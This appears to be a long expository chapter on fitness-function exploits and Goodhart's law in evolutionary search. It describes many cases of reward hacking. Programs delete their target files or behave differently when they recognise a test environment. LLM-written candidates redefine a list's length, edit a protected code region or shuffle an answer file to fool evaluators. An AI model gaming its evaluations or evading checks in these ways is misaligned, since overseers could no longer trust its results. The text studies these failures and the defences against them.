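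(1 − 1/n)^(sᵗ) = 1/n.

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − 1/n) is close to −1/n, gives sᵗ ≈ n ln n, and so

t ≈ (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s.

With 1,000 candidates and tournaments of two, the exploit takes over the population in (6.91 + 1.93)/0.693, or about 12.8, generations. Its share grows from 0.1% to 12% after seven generations, 64% after ten and 98% after twelve. Tournaments of four halve the time.

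Tournaments use only the order of the scores, so the size of the exploit's lead doesn't matter, but with roulette-wheel selection it matters a great deal. Goldberg and Deb show that each type's share after t generations is proportional to its starting share times its score to the power t. In a population of 1,000, an exploit that scores 1.5 times as high as everything else needs about 34 generations to take over, and one that scores 100 times as high needs three.

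These estimates are averages, and they leave out crossover and mutation, which may damage the exploit. In tournaments of two, the descendants of a single exploit die out by chance about one time in five. But if one in 1,000 new candidates is an exploit, a population of 1,000 will, on average, produce another in the next generation.

Ishibashi and colleagues also ran their search without the inspector. The top score rose above 10 billion, whereas the best legitimate packings score about 2.636. They warn that one such program can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. But after they discarded the impossible scores, the best packing from the runs without the inspector was as good as any from the runs with it. The system kept five separate islands and drew 30% of its parents from the lower-scoring four-fifths of the programs, which probably allowed legitimate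 programs to keep reproducing.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it to steer the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The problem applies to a fitness function from the first generation, because the function is the target of selection.

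Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together. Each has a counterpart in evolutionary search.

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. The fastest of 1,000 walking robots, each timed once, owes part of its time to luck.
- Extremal: the proxy follows the goal in the ordinary range, but selection leads out of that range. A simulator that models air resistance well at low speeds breeds vehicles for high speeds, where its equations are wrong.
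- Causal: the proxy and the goal are connected only indirectly, and changing the proxy leaves the goal as it was. Careful programmers write both more comments and more reliable code, so a search that rewards comments produces unreliable programs full of comments.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims responds to the measure. A spam filter evolved on last year's messages fails when spammers learn what it blocks.

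Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest to beat. Both are right in the normal example, where part of the top score is always error but the formula predicts how much. The extremal effect is harder to anticipate. It resembles the table of exploits, where you can't predict the results of large searches from those of small ones.

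*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the harm depends on how often very large errors occur. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the harm is slight. If quality has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, under which large values become rarer only slowly, the average quality of the selected candidates first rises as selection becomes stricter, then falls back to that of random ones. In that case, an extreme score is almost entirely error.

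They illustrate this with a simple recommendation algorithm and a simulated user who gradually comes to like whatever the algorithm shows. The goal and the measure differ only in how fast the user's taste drifts. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, the two scores had a correlation of 0.8. The highest score on the goal was 56,539, but the setting that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal.

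A good correlation in a random sample is therefore weak evidence that a measure is safe to optimize. In the example with one exploit per 1,000 candidates, the correlation between score and quality is 0.68. Without exploits it would be 0.71, a difference few experimenters would notice.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that remain safe however hard one optimizes them. They work in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. A policy states how likely the program is to take each action in each situation. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under the true measure, and J₂(π) the same under the proxy. The two measures are hackable if there are two available policies π and π′ with

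J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the measures rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. A tie on either measure does not count.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a higher score never means fewer clean rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic alone above a clean bedroom and kitchen.

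The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that one can adjust all the action probabilities slightly in any direction. On such a set, a proxy is hackable if it ranks any policies differently from the true measure, unless one of the two gives every policy the same value.

The argument is simplest if a policy may choose randomly between two other policies at the start and follow the chosen one throughout. Suppose the two measures never rank two policies in opposite orders. Consider a mixture that follows a policy that is best on both measures with probability x, and otherwise follows one that is worst on both. Its scores on both measures rise steadily with x. Any other policy ties with the mixture at some x₁ on the true measure and at some x₂ on the proxy. If x₁ and x₂ differed, a mixture with x between them would beat the policy on one measure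 and lose to it on the other, contrary to the assumption. So x₁ = x₂ for every policy, and the two measures give the same ranking.

A genetic algorithm with fixed-length strings has finitely many candidates, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always an informative proxy that is unhackable but doesn't exactly match the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs an extra condition, which rules out only unusual cases. A safe proxy may treat unequal candidates as equal but must never rank a worse one above a better one. Checking this requires the true ranking, which the experimenter lacks, so the result is of limited practical help.

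*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to simulators, on which many evaluators depend. When the set of policies is large, an informative simulator will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order unless its whole ranking is correct. For simulators, restricting the search to finitely many policies does not guarantee safety in general. If the user tolerates small reversals, the simulator is safe for plans up to a length that the paper calculates.

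In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt an economic model of employees with several duties. They conclude that if resources are limited and the evaluation covers only some of the many dimensions of quality, an optimized agent will put too little effort into the others. They regard this as a structural result that better training methods cannot remove. The theorem guarantees some neglect of the unevaluated dimensions, but not that they collapse.

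Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if the proxy and the true measure rank a single pair of policies in opposite order, even if no search would ever find that pair. It also covers policies that are excellent by the true measure and poor by the proxy, which are seldom a danger because optimizing the proxy is unlikely to produce them.

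*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition. It starts from a reference policy, such as current practice, under which the proxy and the goal are correlated. The proxy is hackable if optimizing it leads to worse true results than the reference policy. With random choice as the reference, optimizing the proxy in the table of exploits does no worse than the reference at 100 candidates but does worse at 1,000.

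### When an imperfect measure is good enough

Many proxies remain useful under heavy optimization. The simulator that scored job-assignment rules for Google's data centres was imperfect, but its predictions matched the savings after the chosen rule went into use. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results help to explain such cases. If quality has a thicker tail than error, meaning that extreme values of quality are more common, a very high score mostly reflects quality, and stricter selection makes the measure more reliable. Even in one of their examples where error had the thicker tail and both followed power laws, selection became harmful only when it kept fewer than about one candidate in four million.

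They also offer a rule of thumb for less favorable cases. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. By this rule, a correlation of 0.9 justifies discarding only about half the candidates, and keeping only the top 1% would require 0.99995. The rule is far too cautious for normal errors, where a correlation of 0.71 was enough to make the best of 10,000 a good choice.

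Stopping early helps if quality rises before it falls. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this pattern for a language model that answers school mathematics problems several times and submits the answer that a learned scorer prefers. As the number of attempts grows, accuracy first improves and then declines. But according to Wahi's summary, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that quality can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The experimenter can't tell from the score alone which case applies, and so needs an independent check of quality to know when to stop.

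Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more dramatic version for AI systems that pursue a fixed objective about outcomes. Under their conditions, random behaviour is harmless and a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe, but limiting its capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. These conclusions depend heavily on their assumption that optimizing an arbitrary objective would be far worse than acting at random.

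Another option is to select less strictly. Skalse and colleagues mention quantilizers, which pick at random from a top fraction of the candidates instead of taking the best. In the example with 10,000 candidates, the top 1% contains about 90 ordinary candidates and 10 exploits. A random pick from these 100 has an average quality of 1.5, whereas the top scorer has a quality of −2. A larger search would not change the proportion of exploits in the top 1%.

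Inheritance weakens this protection. If the 100 become parents and their offspring resemble them, exploits make up a tenth of the next generation and all of its top 1%. Lower selection pressure delays the takeover but doesn't prevent it. If the better of two candidates wins a tournament 55% of the time, an exploit takes about 138 generations to fill a population of 1,000, compared with 13 if the better candidate always wins. Legitimate improvement also becomes about ten times slower.

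The extra generations are useful if somebody inspects the candidates in the meantime. A first generation of 1,000 contains one exploit on average, and an experimenter who checks the top few candidates by hand can discard it and keep an ordinary one with a quality of about 2.3. In later generations, the same check may find no ordinary candidate to keep, because programs that share one exploit can fill all the top places, as they did in the worst of the database-scheduling runs.

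## Recorded cases of exploited fitness functions

For decades, researchers in evolutionary search shared stories of exploits mainly by word of mouth, because papers usually describe the experiment that finally worked and researchers treated exploits as nuisances to fix along the way. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published some of these stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for a "greatest hits" collection, with the contributors as co-authors.

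A collection made this way can't show how often exploits occur. Nobody knows how many experiments the contributors ran without incident, people with an odd result had more reason to write in, and the editors picked the stories they liked best. Many of the 32 describe legitimate solutions that surprised their finders, or parallels with biology, rather than exploits. Lehman and colleagues believe that a mismatch between the measure and the intention is probably the field's most common surprise, but they leave measuring how common surprises are to future surveys. The published literature has the opposite bias, because it leaves out most failed attempts.

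The stories are better evidence about how exploits arise. Most describe the fitness function, what evolved and what the researchers changed, so a reader can work out where the measure differed from the goal.

### Measures with a missing condition

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies made of connected blocks and joints driven by small neural networks. He wanted them to walk or crawl, so he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. Instead, the creatures that evolved were tall and rigid, and they moved by falling over. Some added a somersault to get further.

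Falling over scored well because a rigid tower that tips about its base moves its centre sideways by half its height. A ten-metre tower would therefore average half a metre per second over ten seconds without taking a step, and a twenty-metre tower would average one metre per second. A simple mutation can make a creature taller, whereas walking needs limbs and a controller that work together. Sims fixed this by letting each creature fall and settle before scoring started.

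Peter Krčah later bred creatures to jump in a different simulator and also had to change his fitness function. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still, since its centre of gravity was high to begin with. Krčah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start, so a motionless tower scored nothing.

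Some of the new creatures were extremely tall, and their scores were almost ten times better. When Krčah watched them, he saw that each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. Instead of jumping, it kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

Either measure would be a reasonable definition of jumping for animals of a fixed size, but both failed because the search could also change the size of the body. A third possible measure, the height of whichever part is lowest at each moment, could still reward the tall somersaulter, which is probably clear of the ground for an instant while it turns over.

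GenProg evolves repairs for faulty computer programs, and its fitness function is the number of tests that a program passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has no elements out of order.

A complete test would also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. The test writers had human programmers in mind, none of whom would try to fix a sorting program by making it return nothing. In another GenProg project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, and programs evolved that used none because they slept forever.

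A third GenProg project scored programs by how closely their output matched target files stored on the computer. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the target files, which caused it and all the other programs to receive perfect scores. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions eventually led GenProg to produce real repairs in all these cases.

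### Regularities in the test

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes. They presented each network with a series of objects, some food and some poison, and rewarded or punished it for what it ate. They randomly changed which objects were edible every generation, so a network couldn't inherit the answers and would have to learn them.

The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could get every answer right by refusing after food and eating after poison. They fixed this by randomizing the order, which makes the strategy right only about half the time.

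The fitness function in this experiment fully specified the behavior the experimenters wanted, eating food and avoiding poison, but a pattern in their test made it possible to do both without learning.

Charles Ofria had a similar problem that took three attempts to solve. He was studying self-replicating programs and wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication so he could examine another trait on its own. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise again.

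The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those inputs and resumed at full speed outside. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. A program that performs them half the time has a 50% chance of passing the test, and half its copies then replicate faster. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any program that replicated faster than its ancestors, which left no separate test for programs to recognize or pass by luck.

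### Faults in the simulator

A sound fitness function still gives wrong scores if a simulator supplies it with wrong numbers. Sims's swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. His simulator approximated motion in short time steps. This worked well at ordinary speeds, but fast movements built up errors that pushed the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds.

Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots with very few cells evolved, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator pushed the cells back out each time, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The team raised the minimum robot size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator calculated time steps.

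In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Programs scored well if they put little stress on the aircraft and pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over and the simulator recorded it as zero. As a result, some of the worst possible ways to stop an aircraft received perfect scores.

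It isn't always clear whether such a result is an exploit. Researchers at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game *Q\*bert*, using the game's own score as fitness. The player found a sequence of moves that made the game keep awarding points instead of advancing to the next level, which raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. The player succeeded if the goal was the highest possible score, but its result doesn't show whether evolution can learn to play the game as its designers intended.

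### Knowledge nobody had written down

Gagné and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design a system of lenses. The result was twice as good as two families of designs that an earlier study had identified as probably optimal, and it met every formal requirement of the problem. But one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. No optical engineer would consider such a lens, which is probably why nobody had thought to limit the thickness.

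William Punch worked with physicists who were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages called buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms, and candidates with lower energy received higher fitness. The search placed all the atoms on the same point, which is physically impossible but had a very low energy in the model. The physicists changed the model to rule this out, and the next search found another arrangement that scored extremely well but broke a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

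Marc Schoenauer tried to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, using a fitness criterion that was standard in geology. The evolved layouts scored very well, but an expert saw that they were chaotic piles of angular rocks, which nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept.

Such cases are harder to repair than Sims's or Ellefsen's. Once someone notices that food and poison alternate, one change fixes the problem. But a geologist's sense of what rock can look like consists of many facts, most of which the geologist has never had to state. Each patch adds one of these facts to the fitness function, and the next search may produce a layout that violates another. The standard criterion had presumably worked well for geologists because they used it to compare layouts that were already plausible.

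### When a language model writes the mutations

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, extend the earlier collection to machine learning as a whole. They present 26 anecdotes, 16 newly documented by the researchers involved, and mostly leave out experiments staged to provoke bad behaviour. They argue that large language models have not removed the problem and can make it worse. This collection, like the earlier one, is curated, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

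The study of AlphaEvolve by Bäuerle and colleagues comes closer to systematic observation. Its participants were 11 mathematicians, faculty members and senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe, some of whom rarely wrote code. Each received a 45-minute introduction and then worked on problems they chose. The team interviewed participants after three to four weeks, collected their messages from a shared support channel, and logged the set-up of every experiment. Two researchers analysed the interviews and messages independently and compared their findings.

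Bäuerle and colleagues describe reward hacking as a frequent failure in their study of over 2,300 experiments, but they do not report how many experiments involved it. The collections of anecdotes lack even a total number of experiments. Most of Bäuerle's team worked at Google DeepMind, which built the system, but this is unlikely to have led them to exaggerate its failures.

In one of these failures, AlphaEvolve wrote a new type of list and redefined its length. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, which the mathematician writes, but its programs are in Python, where an object can carry its own rule for calculating its length. An evaluator that measures a candidate's list in the usual way runs that rule, so the candidate determines the result. An evaluator can guard against this by first converting the output into plain numbers. Random changes to a string of digits would hardly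 ever produce this trick, because it depends on knowing how the programming language works.

Participants usually revised their set-ups over several short runs before committing to runs of several days. One said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, it was often cheating.

Some revisions were meant to guide the search rather than to stop exploits. One participant wanted to slice all the edges of a shape with as few hyperplanes as possible (a hyperplane is a flat cut in a space of any number of dimensions). Counting hyperplanes gave the search too little guidance, so the participant asked for partial scores, in which 5.1 might mean that a solution used six hyperplanes but nearly managed with five. The participant saw a drawback in the natural choice, giving credit for slicing most of the edges, because slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. A member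 of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions but complete ones would still score best. If the penalty were too small, the search could exploit it by leaving awkward edges unsliced.

### The cache that threw nothing away

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit in unusual detail. A language model stores numbers called keys and values for every token it reads. With a long text, this store, the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. The team used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to try to evolve programs that decide which tokens to keep when most of the cache must be discarded.

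Each candidate program rated the tokens by importance and returned a list of those to keep. Its fitness was the language model's score on a test of how well the model could still use the text. The score was 0.25·S₁ + 0.75·S₂, where S₁ came from a small sample of the test and S₂ from a separate sample. The team left memory savings out of the formula because every program was supposed to keep the same number of tokens.

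In two of four runs, the best program scored 95.6, the same as a model with its full cache. Both programs sorted the tokens correctly but had lost the few characters of code that cut the list to the permitted length. They returned every token, and the evaluator didn't check the number. Because these programs compressed nothing, they lost no information, and no program that kept to the permitted length could beat them by more than a trivial margin.

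The team restored the missing code and tested both programs again, this time on the full test and with 88% of the cache discarded.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No compression | 95.7 |
| The team's best evolved policy | 84.6 |
| Best of five existing methods | 70.6 |
| First exploit, repaired | 68.2 |
| Worst of five existing methods | 42.2 |
| Second exploit, repaired | 27.0 |

The two programs had looked equally excellent, but one was ordinary and the other was worse than every existing method in the comparison. The exploit had hidden a difference of 41 points. (The original runs discarded 83% of the cache, so a small part of the fall may come from the harder condition.)

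The exploit came back in a longer run, even though the team had put the selection step outside the part of the file that comments marked as editable. At step 1,073 the search held a legitimate program that scored 90.7. By step 1,264 the top program scored 95.6, but the code that shortened the list was again missing, this time from the supposedly protected part. Poudel and colleagues had assumed that OpenEvolve enforced the markers, but its standard prompt didn't mention them to the language model, and the software accepted edits anywhere in the file. The evaluator evidently didn't check the length of the list in this run either. The search did not retain the legitimate program, and the team was able to report it as the run's result only because they inspected the history.

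The missing code was quite possibly a mistake, since the model that wrote the mutations was fairly small and worked without a reasoning step during the longer run. Selection favours a mistake that raises the score just as it would a deliberate trick. Poudel and colleagues recommend using a stronger model, which they expect to respect the marked boundaries more often. But in the circle-packing experiments of Ishibashi and colleagues, only the stronger model produced exploits. Both may be right, since a stronger model makes fewer mistakes but is also better at finding tricks. The two studies are too small to be a good basis for choosing a model.

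### How people noticed

The researchers in these cases usually found the exploit by examining the results rather than by rereading the fitness function. Krčah watched the creatures move, and Feldt became suspicious because a hard problem was solved too quickly. Lehman and colleagues advise people who use simulators to look at their solutions regularly and to look for weaknesses in their own design as an opponent would.

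A suspiciously good score can also be accurate. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on a logic problem, and it returned solutions with apparently too few rules to work. His team expected to find a bug in the fitness calculation, so they tested a solution on every possible input, and it was right each time. The solution relied on the order in which the software evaluated its rules. Few problems are small enough to test every input this way.

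Sometimes mathematics supplies a limit that no honest candidate can pass. When the task is to pack 26 circles with radii r₁, …, r₂₆ into a square with sides of length 1, their total area cannot exceed the area of the square, so π·Σrᵢ² ≤ 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σrᵢ)² ≤ 26·Σrᵢ². Together these give

Σrᵢ ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

Any program that reports a higher sum must be wrong. Ishibashi and colleagues applied a similar limit to the runs they had not inspected, discarding every score above 3. Such a limit is easy to check and never rejects a valid packing, but it would miss an exploit that scored 2.7, slightly more than the best known packings. In the cache experiment, the full cache's score was a natural limit, because a compressed cache should rarely match it.

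### Patching the measure and reviewing it beforehand

Changing the fitness function is the most common repair. It works against the exploit that prompted it, but often reveals another. Krčah's second measure failed like his first, Ofria needed three attempts, and Punch's physicists gave up after two. Researchers are more likely to report repairs that took several attempts, so the typical repair is probably easier than these.

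Poudel and colleagues tried to make their patch more general by having the evaluator check the output instead of looking for the missing code. For programs that choose tokens one by one, the list of chosen tokens must have exactly the permitted length, contain no repeats, and include only tokens from the text. The evaluator rejects any program that breaks these rules as invalid and gives it no score. This stops every exploit that works by keeping too many tokens, however the program does it. Subtracting a penalty from the score would have been weaker, because a large enough gain elsewhere could offset it.

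Finding the faults before the search starts would avoid wasted runs. Bäuerle and colleagues gave their mathematicians a test stage, where they could run the starting program and the evaluation function and check the results before committing to a long experiment. A language model also reviewed each set-up for patterns that had previously led to reward hacking. Participants found this helpful, and the team says it caught common problems. But exploits still often emerged during the runs, and the team acknowledges that there is little evidence so far that its tools improve results. The team did not compare a group that had the review with one that didn't. A reviewer that works from a list of known exploits will also tend to miss new ones, such as a redefined length.

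### Barring exploits from reproducing

In Ishibashi and colleagues' experiments, the inspector kept any program it judged to be an exploit from becoming a parent. The team gave every run the same budget of 40 million tokens, which included any tokens used for inspection. They repeated the comparison with and without a feature that lets the agents look up earlier attempts. The table gives the average number of programs per run and the best valid packing from two runs.

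| Model writing the programs | Can look up earlier attempts | Programs, without → with inspector | Best packing, without → with inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 452 → 338 | 2.63599 → 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 742 → 568 | 2.63599 → 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | 110 → 101 | 2.63586 → 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | 90 → 87 | 2.63598 → 2.61232 |

With the stronger model, the inspector reduced the number of programs by about a quarter. It never led to a better packing, and in three of the four comparisons the result was slightly worse. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the inspector helps the stronger model, but this holds only if one includes the impossible scores. Two runs per condition are too few to show that inspection does harm, but they suggest that an inspector may not be worth using where a simple limit on the score can identify the exploits.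 It is better suited to tasks with no such limit.

An inspector must also be extremely reliable during a long search. Suppose a search produces 5,000 programs, 8% of them are exploits, and the inspector has a 99% chance of catching each exploit. On average, four of the 400 exploits get through, and the chance that none does is only about 2%. The inspector would need a 99.8% chance of catching each exploit to have an even chance of catching them all. The exploits that pass are likely to be among the top scorers, and an inspector that missed a program once will probably miss its offspring too.

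*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a project that trains a language model to write and improve machine-learning programs in four ways, including counterparts of mutation and crossover. On difficult tasks, the model sometimes shuffled the contents of the sample answer file, which shows the required format, and submitted the result. Rewards then levelled off at a very low value. An exploit therefore only needs to score better than the honest attempts the model can manage at the time, even if that score is low. The project then had another language model check each program before it ran. A program flagged for cheating is not run and receives −0.5, while valid results score from 0 to 1. The project reports no measurement of how much this helped. A checker of this kind is also an evaluator, so a search can learn to fool it.

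### Keeping the test out of reach

The GenProg program could delete the target files because it had access to them, and the cache exploit recurred because only a comment guarded the protected region. Poudel and colleagues estimate that about ten lines of code would make OpenEvolve reject edits outside the permitted region. They also propose adding a sentence to the prompt telling the language model about the rule, but the rejection would work whether or not the model followed the rule.

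*Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) describes a search for the fastest way to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy. Candidates could rewrite any of the training code, but the evaluator restored its own training data, test data, test sequence length and loss function (the formula that measures the model's errors) when it ran each program, so a program gained nothing by making the test easier.

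This protection also means that a real improvement to the loss function would have no effect. Jin and colleagues accepted this because they had no reliable way to tell a better loss function from one that was merely easier to satisfy. In a run of about 900 programs, their system cut the record training time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds. The restrictions evidently still allowed progress, though the result doesn't show how many exploits they prevented.

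*Evo-Bench* (2026) describes a search that needs even more access, in which a language model rewrites the software that gives another model its instructions and tools. To diagnose failures, the first model may read the test results and expected answers, but it can write only to that software and its own workspace. The scoring code and test definitions stay on a separate system. Write protection would have preserved GenProg's target files, but it would not stop a candidate from returning a list with a custom definition of length.

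It also doesn't stop a model from finding answers elsewhere. Some *Evo-Bench* tasks would be impossible without web search, but a model may come across the test answers while searching. The team added a safeguard against looking up answers, then needed another control for attempts to evade it.

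## The argument that conversation has no score to evolve towards

Somebody had written a fitness function for each of the exploits above, but it is unclear whether anybody can write one for open conversation. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argued in 2019 that nothing in conversation can be scored, so a genetic algorithm would have nothing to select on. Language models have since learned to converse, but their training began with a measure of something other than conversation.

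### Turing's experimenter

The idea of evolving a machine that can talk is older than the genetic algorithm. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

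Later in the paper, Turing considered how to program such a machine. He guessed that it would need no more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace would need about fifty years. A quicker way might be to program a simple "child machine" and teach it. The experimenter would see how well one child machine learned, then try another and see whether it learned better or worse. Turing compared this to evolution, with the child machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes in it as mutations, and the "Judgment of the experimenter" as natural selection.

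Turing hoped that this would be faster than evolution, partly because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation to fix it. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to generate the mutations. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper about AI and natural selection, argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. By that standard, Turing's process is closer to breeding than to natural selection.

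Turing gave no formula for the experimenter's judgment, and a person who can look and decide doesn't need one. But he saw that teaching by judgments alone is slow, because the amount of information a pupil receives through rewards and punishments can't exceed the number applied. A child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times. An experimenter settling 10⁹ binary digits with one yes-or-no verdict a minute would need about 1,900 years without a break. Far fewer verdicts would be enough if many different machines were satisfactory, as Turing expected, but he still wanted the teacher to have other channels, such as instructions in a symbolic language.

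### Why conversation is hard to score

In Go, the rules determine when the game is over and who has won. A conversation ends when somebody stops talking, but that doesn't show whether it succeeded. A caller who hangs up after a minute may have got an answer or given up.

We can write the fitness of a conversational program c as an average over the conversations it might have:

F(c) = E[V(c, p, s)],

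where p is the partner, s is the situation, including everything said so far, and V is the value of the conversation that follows. Taking the average is routine, since the program can hold many sample conversations. The difficulty is in defining V.

Most remarks have many good replies, which makes it hard to score a reply by comparing it with a good one that a person has written. If a friend tells you that her sister has stopped speaking to her, you might ask what happened, say that you are sorry, or talk about your own brother. Each of these replies can also be worded in many ways. A reply with three suitable words to choose from at each of ten points has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions. An evaluator that counted matching words would give most good replies low scores, yet it would hardly distinguish "I would call her" from "I would not call her".

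Whether a friend should be advised to call her sister depends on the two sisters, and whether to advise her at all depends on what she wants. She may only want someone to listen, and she may not say so. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) describe a dialogue in which Mary's seventh remark makes sense only in light of the third. The seventh remark reminds Jack of an experience Mary knows nothing about, and he refers to it in his answer, which surprises Mary but is coherent to Jack. They also point out that the right length for a pause differs between a remembrance dinner and a cocktail party.

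Some effects of a conversation also appear late. Reassurance about a symptom may please a worried person today and delay a visit to the doctor by months. A fitness score based on immediate ratings will reward the reassurance, but if each generation is scored after six months, a search of 50 generations will take 25 years.

The problem is much smaller when the conversation has a definite task. *Document-editing Assistants and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recommends research on assistants that edit documents by voice, because the subject is narrow and the assistant has full access to the document. Landgrebe and Smith likewise accept that machines may learn to book haircuts and hotel rooms. An evaluator can check whether a booking is for the right day.

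### The argument in steps

The passage on scoring is a small part of a larger argument. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human dialogue can't be modelled mathematically and that machines therefore can't master it. They believe artificial general intelligence would require that mastery, so they conclude that it is impossible. On scoring, they reason roughly as follows.

1. Reinforcement learning can improve a machine's behaviour only if the machine can score its own actions automatically, over millions or billions of trials.
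2. Automatic scoring works only in narrow situations with a definite result, such as territory in Go or the amount of debris a machine has cleared.
3. Open conversation has no such result: "There is here nothing to which the needed sorts of scores can be assigned."
4. A machine can't work out a suitable score by observing people, because too few patterns in conversation recur often enough.
5. Reinforcement learning therefore can't produce a machine that converses convincingly.

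This passage doesn't mention genetic algorithms, but it applies to them too, because they also depend on repeated evaluation.

A genetic algorithm does ask for less than Landgrebe and Smith assume. They say that the machine must be able to score every move, whereas selection needs only a verdict on which of two whole programs is better, which people can often give. (Their requirement is too strict for reinforcement learning as well. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned from whether it won or lost the whole game.)

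Landgrebe and Smith argue separately against learning from recorded conversations. They say human dialogue varies as much as human life does, so no collection of examples could be large enough. A recording also contains only what people said, not how they understood each other.

### What they say about evolution

At the end of the paper, Landgrebe and Smith concede that an entity with real intentions could evolve to hold convincing conversations if it had enough time and environmental pressure and could modify itself the way our ancestors' genes changed over some three million years.

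Their later book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition 2025), argues that, for mathematical reasons, AI can't equal human intelligence. They have also argued that machines couldn't evolve as organisms do, because engineers build a machine from a model with a fixed set of possible states, and living things have no such set. Most genetic algorithms do have a fixed set, since the encoding determines all possible candidates in advance. But that set can be enormous. The strings of a million binary digits include every program that fits into 125 kilobytes. Whether a search can find a good program among them depends largely on the score.

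The concession weakens the argument about scoring. Natural selection acted on survival and reproduction, and the ability to talk presumably spread because it helped with both. A skill can therefore evolve without a score of its own if it helps with something that selection acts on.

### Testing the premises

Landgrebe and Smith are right that large searches need automatic scoring. If each of 5,000 candidates held 20 ten-minute conversations with people, that would take a million minutes, or more than eight years of full-time work. But this limits the size of the search, and a person can still compare a few dozen candidates, as Turing's experimenter would have done.

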